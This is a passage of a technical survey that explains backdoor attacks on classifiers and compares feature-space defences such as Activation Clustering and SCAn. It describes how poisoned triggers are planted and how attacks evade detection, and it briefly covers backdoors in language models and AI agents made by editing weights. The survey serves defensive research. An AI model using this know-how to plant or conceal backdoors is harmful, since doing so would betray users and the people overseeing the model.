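# Feature-space backdoor defences: how they work and how they compare

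## Backdoors, internal representations and how a defence is measured

A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. The backdoored model handles ordinary inputs about as well as a clean model, but gives an output the attacker chose when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or property the attacker fixed in advance. The attacker plants the backdoor during training or by tampering with the weights afterwards. Backdoors differ in this way from adversarial examples, where someone perturbs an input to fool an unaltered model.

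Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, were the first to demonstrate backdoors in deep networks. They trained street-sign classifiers that misclassified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the signs carried an image the size of a Post-it note. On unmarked signs, the classifiers were almost as accurate as networks without the backdoor. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, the backdoor raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points. A customer who checks such a model on held-out clean data will therefore find nothing wrong, so defenders look for other evidence.

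### How an attacker plants a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label any picture with a certain small patch as "bird". The attacker stamps the patch on 250 photographs of planes, changes their labels to "bird" and adds them to the training set. The victim then trains the classifier as usual. Nothing in those 250 images except the patch points to "bird", so training strengthens the link between the patch and the label. When the attacker later stamps the patch on a new photograph of a plane, the classifier labels it "bird".

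Here "bird" is the target class and the 250 altered photographs are the poisoned samples. Tran, Li and Mądry ran this experiment in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), using several pairs of classes and marks as small as a single pixel. With 250 poisoned samples, their models reached 92–93% accuracy on ordinary test images, the same as a model trained on clean data. The poisoned models also assigned close to 90% of the triggered test images to the target class.

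A backdoor planted with images from a single class can also work on images from other classes. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) poisoned a traffic-sign dataset with images from one class, which made up 0.5% of the training set. The resulting model classified 54.6% of triggered images from across all classes as the target class. When the poisoned images came from ten classes and made up 4.9% of the training set, the figure rose to 95.8%.

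The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. It is hard to interpret unless the report states whether it is relative to the whole training set or to the size of the target class. In the CIFAR-10 example, 250 images are 0.5% of the whole training set but 5% of the size of the target class. The gap widens with the number of classes. On a balanced dataset with 1,000 classes, an attacker who poisons every image of one class has poisoned 0.1% of the data.

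Relabelling planes as birds makes this a dirty-label attack. Anyone who looks through the training set can spot it, because a plane labelled "bird" is an obvious mistake. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. This is harder because a bird with a patch still looks like a bird, so the network can learn the label without the patch. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found that stamping an arbitrary trigger on target-class images did little on CIFAR-10 unless about 70% of the class carried it. They made a clean-label attack work by designing the trigger to suit the target class, and needed to poison only 0.5% of that class, or 0.05% of the whole training set.

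Attackers also differ in how much they control. Some can only contribute training data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knows neither the victim's model nor the rest of the training data. About 50 poisoned samples among some 600,000 face photographs were enough for a success rate above 90%. Other attackers train the model themselves and hand it over, so the victim may never see the poisoned data.

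Six attacks recur in tests of defences:

- **BadNets** stamps a fixed patch on some images and relabels them to the target class, as in the CIFAR-10 example.
- **Blended**, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a whole picture *k*, such as a cartoon or random noise, faintly into the image *x*, giving (1 − α)*x* + α*k* with a small α such as 0.2. It is a dirty-label attack.
- **WaNet** bends the image slightly along a fixed warping field and adds no new content. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, gave the attacker control of training, and also trained on differently warped images with correct labels so that only the chosen warp would set off the backdoor.
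- **SIG** adds a faint sinusoidal signal to target-class images and keeps their labels. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, poisoned 20% or more of the target class; on handwritten digits, success fell quickly below that share.
- **Narcissus** is the clean-label attack of Zeng and colleagues. The attacker optimises the trigger so that it points towards the inside of the target class, and needs training images from that class only, plus public images of a similar sort.
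- **TaCT**, from Tang and colleagues, ties the trigger to chosen source classes. The attacker adds correctly labelled "cover" images of other classes that also carry the trigger, so the network has to learn that the patch counts on a plane, say, but not on a truck.

### What a representation is

An image classifier passes its input through a series of layers. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, write the whole network as two functions in sequence:

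F(x) = l(f(x))

The feature extractor *f* is every layer of the network before the last, and it turns an image into a list of numbers. The final linear layer *l* computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of those numbers, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The list *f(x)* is the representation of image *x*, and the space of all such lists is the feature space, or latent space. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Its representation has 64 numbers in the ResNet-20 that Qi and colleagues used, 512 in VGG-16 and 1,280 in MobileNet-V2.

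Every layer produces a representation. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to more abstract properties. Defenders usually use the output of the penultimate layer, which feeds into the final linear layer, and Tang and colleagues define "representation" as this output. The choice of layer is partly empirical. Tran and colleagues used a slightly earlier point, the second-to-last residual unit (a block of layers near the end of the network), because their method removed the most poisoned images there on average. The method worked on many of the later layers but failed on raw pixels, because the trigger's signal was too weak to stand out.

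The two-part structure also explains why a defender might hope to find signs of a backdoor in the representations. The network classifies a patched plane as a "bird" when the linear layer scores its representation highest for "bird", but that representation may lie away from those of real birds. Many feature-space defences make the stronger assumption that poisoned and clean samples of the target class form distinct groups, a property called latent separability. Gu and colleagues had already seen a hint of this in one of their street-sign models, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present.

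### Where and when a defender can intervene

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 183 backdoor defences, sorts the methods into three domains. Input-space defences examine samples before they enter the model, for instance by looking for a suspicious patch in an image. Feature-space defences pass samples through the network and look for anomalies in the representations. Parameter-space defences search the weights for outliers that may belong to a backdoor. The domains overlap, and Abad and colleagues list several methods under two of them.

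They also sort defences by stage (before, during or after training). *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 32 implemented defences, adds a fourth stage, inference, when the model is in use. The stage largely determines what the defender needs. One recurring requirement is a trusted set, a small collection of samples the defender knows are clean.

| Stage | What the defender holds | What the defender does |
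|---|---|---|
| Before training | The training data, often with a trusted set | Finds and removes poisoned samples |
| During training | The training data and full control of the procedure | Trains so that the backdoor does not take hold |
| After training | The model's weights, usually with a trusted set | Decides whether the model has a backdoor, or removes it |
| At inference | The running model and each incoming input, usually with a trusted set | Rejects triggered inputs or corrects the prediction |

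Feature-space methods are hard to place in this scheme because representations exist only once there is a network to produce them. To clean a training set in feature space, the defender trains a model on the suspect data, reads the representations, deletes the suspicious samples and trains again. Abad and colleagues classify the method of Tran and colleagues as "in-training", while Wu and colleagues classify it as "post-training". A method's requirements are a more reliable guide to who can use it than its label. The method of Tran and colleagues requires the suspect training data and the means to train twice, so someone who has only downloaded a finished model cannot use it.

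A defender at inference who works in feature space needs access to the model's activations. An interface that returns only labels will not do.

The trusted set is a demanding requirement. Wu and colleagues give several fine-tuning defences clean data equal to 5% of the training set, which on CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images. Tang and colleagues tried sizes from 10% down to 1%. Someone has to verify that those images are clean, and visual inspection catches a plane labelled "bird" but can miss a correctly labelled bird with a faint pattern across it. CLP, a pruning method in the benchmark, needs no trusted set because it uses only the model's weights.

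### The measures

Two numbers describe a backdoored model, before or after a defence. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output:

ASR = triggered test inputs assigned to the target class / all triggered test inputs

The test inputs for ASR should come from outside the target class. If the target class were "bird" and a tenth of the inputs were birds, even a model without a backdoor would score an ASR of nine or ten per cent by classifying the patched birds correctly.

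Qi and colleagues use two further rates for detectors that clean a training set. The elimination rate is the share of poisoned samples removed, and the sacrifice rate is the share of clean samples removed. Suppose a detector deletes 240 of the 250 poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 example, along with 1,000 of the 50,000 clean ones. Its elimination rate is 96% and its sacrifice rate is 2%. Both figures look good, although about four in five of the deleted images were clean.

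A high elimination rate does not guarantee a low ASR, because the remaining poisoned samples may be enough to implant the backdoor again. Qi and colleagues found that a Blended attack on CIFAR-10 had an ASR of 89.0% with 150 poisoned samples and 69.7% with 50. On those figures, a detector that removed two thirds of the poisoned samples at random would lower the ASR by only about 19 percentage points. For this reason, they also retrain the model on the cleaned data and report its ASR and clean accuracy.

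Detectors that check single inputs give each a suspicion score, and the defender rejects inputs above a threshold. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, list the true positive rate (the share of triggered inputs caught) and the false positive rate (the share of clean inputs wrongly rejected) among the standard measures. Both rates depend on the threshold. AUROC summarises them across all thresholds as the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random triggered input above a random clean one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC does not measure how well the detector performs at the threshold the defender uses. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, a false positive rate of 1% at that threshold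 means about 100 false alarms for every triggered input.

The defence effectiveness rating (DER) combines ASR and clean accuracy in a single score. Wu and colleagues take it from the paper on FT-SAM, a fine-tuning defence:

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔCA) + 1] / 2

ΔASR is how much the defence lowers ASR, and ΔCA is how much it lowers clean accuracy, both as fractions of 1. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, so scores just above that are poor. The score also depends on the strength of the attack. Even a perfect defence scores only 0.8 against an attack with an ASR of 60%.

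An invented example shows why a low ASR alone does not prove that a defence works. Three defences are applied separately to a backdoored CIFAR-10 model with "bird" as the target class. The table includes one more measure from Wu and colleagues, robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class.

| | ASR | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
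| No defence | 90% | 93% | 8% | 0.500 |
| Defence A | 0% | 10% | 11% | 0.535 |
| Defence B | 2% | 92% | 15% | 0.935 |
| Defence C | 4% | 91% | 86% | 0.920 |

Defence A has the lowest ASR, but it has ruined the model, which now labels every input "cat". The failure shows up as low clean accuracy, which also lowers the defence's DER. Abad and colleagues found a similar problem in practice, where some defences suppressed difficult triggers only by reducing clean accuracy to below 10%.

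Defence B's failure is harder to detect. The model no longer classifies the patched planes as birds, but it now classifies most of them as ships or trucks, so the patch still causes wrong predictions. Neither ASR nor clean accuracy detects this, and DER, which is calculated from those two, ranks B above C. Only robust accuracy shows that C is the only defence that restored the right answers.

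## The assumptions that feature-space defences share

A defender who works in feature space usually has no description of the trigger, only representations and an assumption about how a backdoor would appear in them. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argued that every backdoor defence depends on such an assumption, because a trigger can be indistinguishable from an ordinary feature of the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on the result was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on anything else. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to change the training data, since adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". A detector therefore needs an assumption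 about how backdoors differ from ordinary features to justify flagging the hat but not the cat's ears.

### Latent separability

The best-known feature-space detectors assume latent separability. Qi and colleagues state it for a model that the defender has trained in the ordinary way on the poisoned dataset. Let *f* be the model's feature extractor, and let *yᵢ* be the label that image *xᵢ* carries in the dataset, which for a relabelled image is the attacker's label. The representations of class *c* form the set

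H_c = { f(xᵢ) : yᵢ = c }

The defender assumes that this set forms two separate clusters for the target class, one of poisoned samples and one of clean samples, and a single cluster for every other class. The defender tests each class for two clusters, separates them in the class that has them, and deletes the cluster that looks poisoned.

In the CIFAR-10 example, the set for "bird" holds 5,000 real birds and 250 patched planes, while the set for "truck" holds only trucks. If the patched planes mix with the birds, the defender has no separate group to remove. If the trucks split into front views and side views, the defender may clean the wrong class. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), which studies triggers that work on models nobody has attacked, gives evidence of this second problem. It tests Activation Clustering, a detector that divides each class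 in two and scores how cleanly the halves separate. The scores for sets with and without triggered images overlapped, and many of the highest scores belonged to clean sets. The test was hard for the method because nobody had planted these backdoors, but high scores on clean data would mislead a defender in any case.

For planted backdoors, the assumption often holds. Qi and colleagues plotted the target class for six existing attacks on CIFAR-10, including BadNets, Blended and TaCT, and saw a notable separation in every plot, though it was weakest for Blended. Newer defences still build on this pattern. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), for example, describes a method that uses two clusters in latent space to pick out the clean samples of the target class.

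### Why the two groups form

Qi and colleagues offer two explanations, which they regard as heuristic and complementary. One is that the trigger's signal must overpower the image's true features. Suppose the network scores an unpatched plane higher as a plane than as a bird, by a margin *m*. Let δ be the change that the patch makes to the representation, and let *w* be the final layer's weights for each class. The patched plane scores higher as a bird only if

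(w_bird − w_plane) · δ > m

The more clearly the picture shows a plane, the harder the patch has to push. Tran and colleagues expected training to amplify this push, because the patch alone is a strong indicator of the label. As the push grows, the patched planes move further from the real birds. The inequality alone does not guarantee this separation, since a push of the right size and direction could place a patched plane in the middle of the birds. The explanation requires the push to be too large or to point somewhere real birds do not lie.

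The other explanation is that the network learns a separate shortcut. The rule "patch means bird" has nothing to do with wings or feathers, so the network in effect learns two almost unrelated tasks. Ordinary training does not draw their representations together, so they can stay apart even if the trigger's signal is modest.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), which introduced that detector, starts from the slightly different assumption that a real bird and a patched plane receive the same label for different reasons. The network recognises bird features in the first, and plane features together with the patch in the second. On this view, the representation still contains plane features, whereas a pure shortcut would ignore them.

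TaCT helps to tell these ideas apart. A network would misclassify its cover images, such as patched trucks labelled "truck", if it relied on the patch alone or if the patch overrode everything else. Qi and colleagues still saw a clear separation under TaCT when they trained with standard data augmentation (random alterations of the training images). Separation therefore does not require a pure shortcut, and the idea that plane and patch act together fits this case better.

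The assumption is less reliable for clean-label attacks. A poisoned bird image already shows a bird, so the trigger doesn't have to override the features of another class. Abbasi and colleagues note that attackers craft such samples to lie on or near the clean data, which defeats simple spectral filters. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test with 800 images, of which 100 were poisoned. The experimenters gave the spectral defence of Tran and colleagues the class to search and let it flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, it found no poisoned images. Picking 135 images at random would have caught about 17, so the poisoned images must have looked more typical of their class than the average clean one. Other clean-label attacks do leave a cluster, including the one that Qi and colleagues plotted.

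Whether clean and poisoned samples appear as two groups also depends on the method the defender uses to look for them. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a clustering method that could not separate the samples well when the trigger on CIFAR-10 was a single pixel. Tran and colleagues removed many or all of the poisoned samples in a set of attacks that included single-pixel triggers. In their data, clean and poisoned images overlapped heavily when compared by the length of their representations or by their position along a random direction. They separated clearly only along the direction in which the representations varied most.

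### What else the methods assume

Even with latent separability, the defender must know which cluster to delete and which layer to read, and must have the necessary data. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) presents a more recent detector that drops some of these requirements. The table compares it with the two older detectors and with two broader families of defence.

| Method | Poisoned samples must be a minority | Where it looks | Trusted set | Training data |
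|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | Yes | Last hidden layer | No | Yes |
| Spectral signatures (Tran and colleagues) | Yes, below a known bound | One late layer | No | Yes |
| FLARE | No explicit size rule | All hidden layers | No | Yes |
| Checks on single inputs | Not applicable | Varies | Usually | No |
| Pruning and fine-tuning | Not applicable | Varies | Usually | No |

Feature-space defences assume that poisoned samples are a minority of their class. Finding two clusters does not show which one is poisoned, so Activation Clustering, as Hou and colleagues describe it, treats the smaller one as poisoned. Tran and colleagues require that less than half of the class be poisoned, and the defender must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples.

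This assumption depends on the poisoned share of the target class, which can be large even when only a few per cent of the training set is poisoned. Hou and colleagues poison 10% of the whole training set in their experiments. On CIFAR-10 that is 5,000 images, as many as the target class originally contains. If the attacker takes them all from other classes and relabels them "bird", half of the images labelled "bird" are poisoned. If the attacker draws them from the whole dataset, they include some of the real birds, so poisoned images become a slight majority. A defender who deletes the smaller cluster would then delete the clean one. Small classes are vulnerable at much lower poisoning rates, since 250 poisoned images outnumber the clean ones in a class of 200.

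**A trusted set.** A defender can also use known clean samples to identify the clean cluster, because most of them should fall inside it. The training-data detector of Tang and colleagues uses a trusted set. So do most methods that check single inputs, which need examples of normal activity for comparison, and most methods that prune or fine-tune a model, which need clean data to preserve its accuracy. The trusted samples must resemble the data the model will receive in use, or ordinary inputs will look abnormal. They also contain no triggers, so the defender can learn from them what clean representations look like but not where triggered ones will lie.

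**The right layer.** Hou and colleagues examined the usual choice, the last hidden layer, under two kinds of attack that have no single target class. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts the model's prediction from the true class to the next one, so a plane with the trigger is classified as a car. In an untargeted attack, the attacker gives each poisoned image a random label. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and plotted the representations of 2,000 training images at various depths using t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions and is designed to keep neighbours close together.

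With a BadNets patch, poisoned images were clearly separated from clean ones in early and middle layers under both versions of the attack. In the all-to-all version, this separation faded in the deeper layers, which most detectors use. With WaNet's warping and all-to-all labels, Hou and colleagues saw little separation in most layers.

The explanations for latent separability suggest why. In an all-to-all attack, the patch does not determine the label, so the network has to recognise the plane before it can output "car". It cannot ignore the plane or let the patch override it. The training curves fit this explanation. When all poisoned images had one target label, the ASR quickly approached 100% during the first ten passes through the data, but in the all-to-all versions it stayed below the accuracy on clean images.

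These plots give a visual impression and pool all ten classes, but latent separability is a claim about one class at a time. In deep layers the images tend to group by label, and a split inside each group could be hard to see on such a plot. The all-to-all attack still creates a problem for the formal assumption, because every class contains poisoned samples and there is no single odd class to find. Hou and colleagues respond by combining activations from all hidden layers.

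**Training data to inspect.** Defences that cluster or spectrally filter poisoned examples need access to the training data, as Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lazare, veni foras*. These defences can find a backdoor only if the attacker planted it in that data. The paper's attack changes the finished model directly, so even a defender with the complete original dataset would find no poisoned samples in it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), which is based on the paper, reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can backdoor a capable AI agent.

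*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the attacker must be able to alter the stored weights, and that Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. In Microsoft's tests, a detector built by an AI agent flagged 91.4% of the edited models from their weights, without a clean copy for comparison, but it also flagged 9.7% of the unedited ones. One of the researchers said that reliable detection requires the original weights. These results support parameter-space defences. Because the attack edits stored weights, it rules out feature-space methods that clean training data, but not those that check each input as it arrives.

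### Whether a backdoor must leave a trace

Each of these assumptions can fail separately, but an attack that breaks one may still leave some other trace. Tran and colleagues described their spectral signature as a property of all backdoor attacks known in 2018. They wrote that an attacker would have to rule out such signatures, or show that ordinary training never creates them, to avoid detection this way. According to Qi and colleagues, attackers who control the training process have since made poisoned and clean representations indistinguishable. Attackers who only contribute data have not fully achieved this. Qi and colleagues designed attacks of this kind to suppress the separation between poisoned and clean samples, but some difference remained when they fitted a linear boundary with full knowledge of which samples were poisoned.

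Khaddaj and colleagues look for the trace in the effect of the training data. Let *g(k)* be the model's expected output on examples with a given feature when exactly *k* training examples contain that feature. They define the feature's strength as the effect of one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A backdoor succeeds only if *g* is much higher with the number of poisoned examples the attacker supplies than with none. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They argue that any stronger feature would itself make a more effective trigger. This assumption ties detection to the attack's success, but measuring a feature's strength takes a lot of compute. To illustrate feature strength on CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned dataset, although their practical detector uses an approximation that needs less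 compute.

Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, planted backdoors in language models that use continuous latent reasoning, which means they feed vectors of activations back into themselves instead of writing out intermediate steps in words. Parekh proved that if a model has a linear readout (a final linear layer like that of an image classifier), a working backdoor must leave a linearly separable trace in its representations.

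The argument is short. Let *W_a* and *W_b* be the weights for the attacker's answer and the correct answer, and let *h* be the last representation. Suppose the model gives answer *a* to one triggered input and answer *b* to one clean input. Since the model picks the answer with the highest score,

W_a · h(triggered) > W_b · h(triggered)

W_b · h(clean) > W_a · h(clean)

The triggered representation therefore has a positive value along the direction W_a − W_b, and the clean representation has a negative value. The proof requires only that the ASR and clean accuracy are both above zero.

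The guarantee is correspondingly weak. It places one triggered and one clean sample on opposite sides of a boundary, but the same is true of any two inputs that the model classifies differently, such as a clean bird and a clean plane. In the CIFAR-10 example, this direction separates a patched plane from an unpatched plane, but correctly classified birds fall on the same side as the patched plane. If an attacker gave patched planes exactly the same representations as real birds, the proposition would still hold, but the target class would have no second cluster.

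Parekh's measurements show much more separation than the proposition guarantees. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on representations labelled "triggered" or "clean", reached an AUROC of 1.0 when between 1% and 10% of the training examples were poisoned. It stayed at 1.0 even when Parekh trained the model to hide the difference and shrank the distance between triggered and clean representations to a sixteenth of its original size. However, training the probe requires triggered examples that are already identified as such.

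Spectral analysis does not use these labels and was less reliable. The table gives Parekh's results for a small model on two reasoning tasks. The spread ratio is the variance of triggered representations within each class divided by the variance between classes, so a lower value means tighter groups.

| Task | Poisoning rate (all training examples) | ASR | Spread ratio | Spectral AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
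| True or false | 0% | about 0% | 647,367 | 0.500 |
| True or false | 1% | 63% | 983 | 0.852 |
| True or false | 5% | 99.5% | 196 | 0.992 |
| True or false | 10% | 100% | 56 | 0.587 |
| Multiple choice | 15% | 100% | 2.3 | 0.931 |

Parekh explains the fall from 0.992 to 0.587 by convergence in training. As the triggered representations collapse into tight groups, the direction of greatest variation comes to reflect the difference between "true" and "false", which carries little information about the trigger. However, the two figures come from separate models with different poisoning rates, not from one model at different stages of training. The multiple-choice model's representations had collapsed even further and it still gave 0.931, so tight grouping alone cannot explain the fall. Having only two possible answers probably matters too.

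On a model with three billion parameters, Parekh also tried methods that use no knowledge of the trigger. Distance from the centre of the representations gave an AUROC of 0.001, and k-means clustering gave 0.086. Parekh describes the first result as near chance, but chance is 0.5, and 0.001 means that almost every triggered input scored below almost every clean one. The backdoor had left a strong trace, but at the opposite end of the scale from where a defender would look for outliers. Without triggered examples, the defender could not have known to reverse the scale.

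Cryptographic work points to a limit on detection. Earlier researchers proved that, for theoretical constructions such as simple random networks with one hidden layer, no practical test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) built backdoors in modern image classifiers and conjecture that these have the same property. These results are compatible with Parekh's proposition because they concern a defender who has the model but not the trigger, whereas the proposition compares a triggered input with a clean one.

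## Finding poisoned training data by clustering activations

Activation Clustering checks each class of the suspect training data separately for latent separability. Bryant Chen, Wilka Carvalho and colleagues proposed it in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* and described it as the first method to find backdoor poisoning without a trusted set. Later clustering detectors follow the same general procedure but change one or more steps.

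### Activation Clustering

The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the ordinary way, so that it learns the backdoor if there is one.
2. Pass every training sample through the network and store the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the activations by label, so that everything labelled "bird" forms one set.
4. Compress each set to ten dimensions with independent component analysis (ICA), which rewrites the activations as a mixture of statistically independent signals.
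5. Split each set in two with the k-means algorithm.
6. Decide whether either half is poisoned.

The compression matters because k-means relies on distances, which become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Bryant Chen and colleagues found ICA more effective than principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. Six, ten and fourteen components worked about equally well.

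K-means with two clusters starts from two provisional centres. It assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. For clusters A and B with means *m_A* and *m_B*, it tries to minimise

Σ_{z in A} ‖z − m_A‖² + Σ_{z in B} ‖z − m_B‖²

Adding a second centre lowers this total for any set of points that are not all identical. K-means therefore splits clean classes in two as well as poisoned ones, so finding two clusters is not evidence of an attack. Detection depends on the rule in step 6.

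Bryant Chen and colleagues originally tested the method on images and text. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they inverted some pixels in one corner and relabelled each altered digit as the next one up, so every class received poisoned images. With 10% of each class poisoned, the method classified 99.97% of the images correctly as clean or poisoned, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no errors on traffic signs with 15% or 33% of a class poisoned, or on film reviews, where the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse" and the poisoned reviews made up 10% of the negative class. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) describes the same procedure for models that process computer programs.

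Bryant Chen and colleagues tested whether a varied class would split into its natural subgroups instead of into clean and poisoned images. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with altered 4s, 5s and 6s. The method still correctly classified 99.9% of the images as clean or poisoned. They suggest that the network didn't have to learn to distinguish 7s from 8s within the merged class, but did have to distinguish both from 4s. The activations of a poisoned 4 therefore stay close to those of real 4s and far from those of the 7s, 8s and 9s.

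### Deciding whether a cluster is poisoned

Bryant Chen and colleagues proposed three decision rules. The one that needs the least computation compares the sizes of the two clusters. If the attacker could have poisoned at most *p* per cent of a class, the defender flags a cluster that holds less than *p* per cent of that class. This works if clean classes tend to split more evenly.

Another rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For one sample, let *a* be its mean distance to the other members of its cluster and *b* its mean distance to the members of the other cluster. Its silhouette is

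(b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score, averaged over all samples, is near 1 for two tight, distant clusters and near 0 when a single group has been split arbitrarily. The defender flags classes with a high average and treats the smaller cluster in each as poisoned.

Exclusionary reclassification takes more computation. The defender removes a cluster, trains a new network on the remaining data, and classifies the removed samples with it. The new network should classify most of the samples as birds if the cluster holds real birds, but as planes if it holds patched planes, because it has not learned the backdoor. The score is the number of samples classified as their given label divided by the number classified as the most common other class, and a score below 1 indicates poison. The result also reveals the source class, so the defender can restore the original labels and continue training.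 On MNIST, this repair took 14 passes over the relabelled samples, compared with 80 passes over the whole dataset to retrain from scratch.

Bryant Chen and colleagues applied all three rules to poisoned and clean versions of ten classes:

| Measure | Range in poisoned classes | Range in clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples in the smaller cluster | 9–29% | 30–47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09–0.33 | 0.07–0.11 |
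| Exclusionary reclassification score | 0–0.13 | 3.54–315.5 |

"Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering" recommends exclusionary reclassification, the only one of its three tests that leaves a clear gap between poisoned and clean classes. The cluster-size rule separates them by only one percentage point. The silhouette scores overlap, and one class of traffic signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

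Bryant Chen and colleagues suggested a silhouette threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but this range does not carry over to other networks. In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with two versions of one architecture. They had to set the threshold at 0.52 for the wide version and 0.29 for the compact one to avoid false alarms on clean data. At 0.52, the detector missed most of their 18 attacks.

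K-means also struggles when the attacker poisons only a small part of the class. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a share α of a class of *N* samples is poisoned, and the centres of the clean and poisoned groups are a distance *D* apart. Separating the groups lowers the k-means total by *N*α(1 − α)*D*². Suppose also that both groups vary naturally along some other direction, with standard deviation σ and a bell-shaped distribution. Cutting the class in half along that direction lowers the total by about 0.64*N*σ². K-means prefers the cut that exposes the poison only if

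α(1 − α)D² > 0.64σ²

For k-means to separate the poisoned samples from the clean ones, the two groups need to be about 1.8 standard deviations apart if a quarter of the class is poisoned, and more than five apart if only 2.5% is. If they are closer than that, k-means can reduce within-cluster variance more by splitting the clean samples.

In *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) varied the share of the target class that was poisoned on MNIST. Activation Clustering with the size rule reached an AUROC of 0.997 when 18.6% of the class was poisoned, but only 0.563 at 2.5%. The original Activation Clustering experiments used shares from about 10% to 33%, a range that suits the method.

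Researchers use the two-cluster design despite these weaknesses. *FL-PBM* (2026), a defence for federated learning (where many parties train a shared model without pooling their data), fits two bell-shaped clusters to each class and treats the larger cluster as clean. It checks the split with the silhouette score.

### SCAn and source-specific triggers

In an ordinary backdoor, the trigger largely determines the representation. When Tang and colleagues pasted a trigger onto random images that belonged to no class, a backdoored traffic-sign model assigned at least 98.7% of them to the target class. Their TaCT attack instead uses cover images to make the representation of a patched plane depend on the plane as well as the patch. When they plotted the target class's representations along the two directions of greatest variance, triggered and clean images formed separate groups under an ordinary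 attack but mixed under TaCT.

Plain k-means misses such an attack because it weights all directions equally when measuring distance and is run on one class at a time. Bird photographs may vary greatly in pose and lighting, and this variation can hide a smaller but consistent shift between birds and patched planes. The defender cannot tell from the mixed class alone which differences are normal.

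Tang and colleagues designed SCAn, the Statistical Contamination Analyzer, to learn normal variation from the other classes. They model the representation *r* of a clean sample of class *c* as

r = μ_c + ε

All members of a class share the identity vector μ_c. The variation ε is how one image differs from the rest, for instance in pose or lighting. The key assumption is that ε follows the same distribution in every class. This is plausible for traffic signs and for faces, since people smile and turn their heads in similar ways. A poisoned class contains two identities, μ₁ for real birds and μ₂ for patched planes, with the same kind of variation around each.

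The defender runs an expectation-maximisation algorithm on a trusted set to estimate the typical variation. The defender knows neither the identities nor the variations, so the algorithm starts with a guess at how widely each is spread. It uses this guess to infer each class's identity and each image's variation, updates the spreads from the result, and repeats. The most important output is the covariance matrix *S* of the variation, which records how much images of the same class normally differ in each direction.

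SCAn then splits each class of the suspect data into two groups. It starts with a random assignment, estimates μ₁ and μ₂, and computes the direction that best separates them given the normal variation:

v = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

This is linear discriminant analysis. Multiplying by *S*⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which all classes vary a lot and more to those in which they vary little. SCAn reassigns each sample by its position along *v* and repeats until the groups stop changing. The procedure resembles k-means with distances measured in units of normal variation, so a small shift in an unusual direction can outweigh a large shift in a common one, such as lighting.

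The split always produces two groups, as in k-means, so SCAn needs a test of whether the second group is real. For each class it computes a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better two identities explain the representations than one:

J = Σ_r [ (r − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ_c) − (r − μ_j)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ_j) ]

Here μ_j is the identity of the group to which sample *r* belongs. A second identity improves the fit even for a clean class, so SCAn compares *J* across classes. It measures how far each class lies from the median *J*, using the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from that median:

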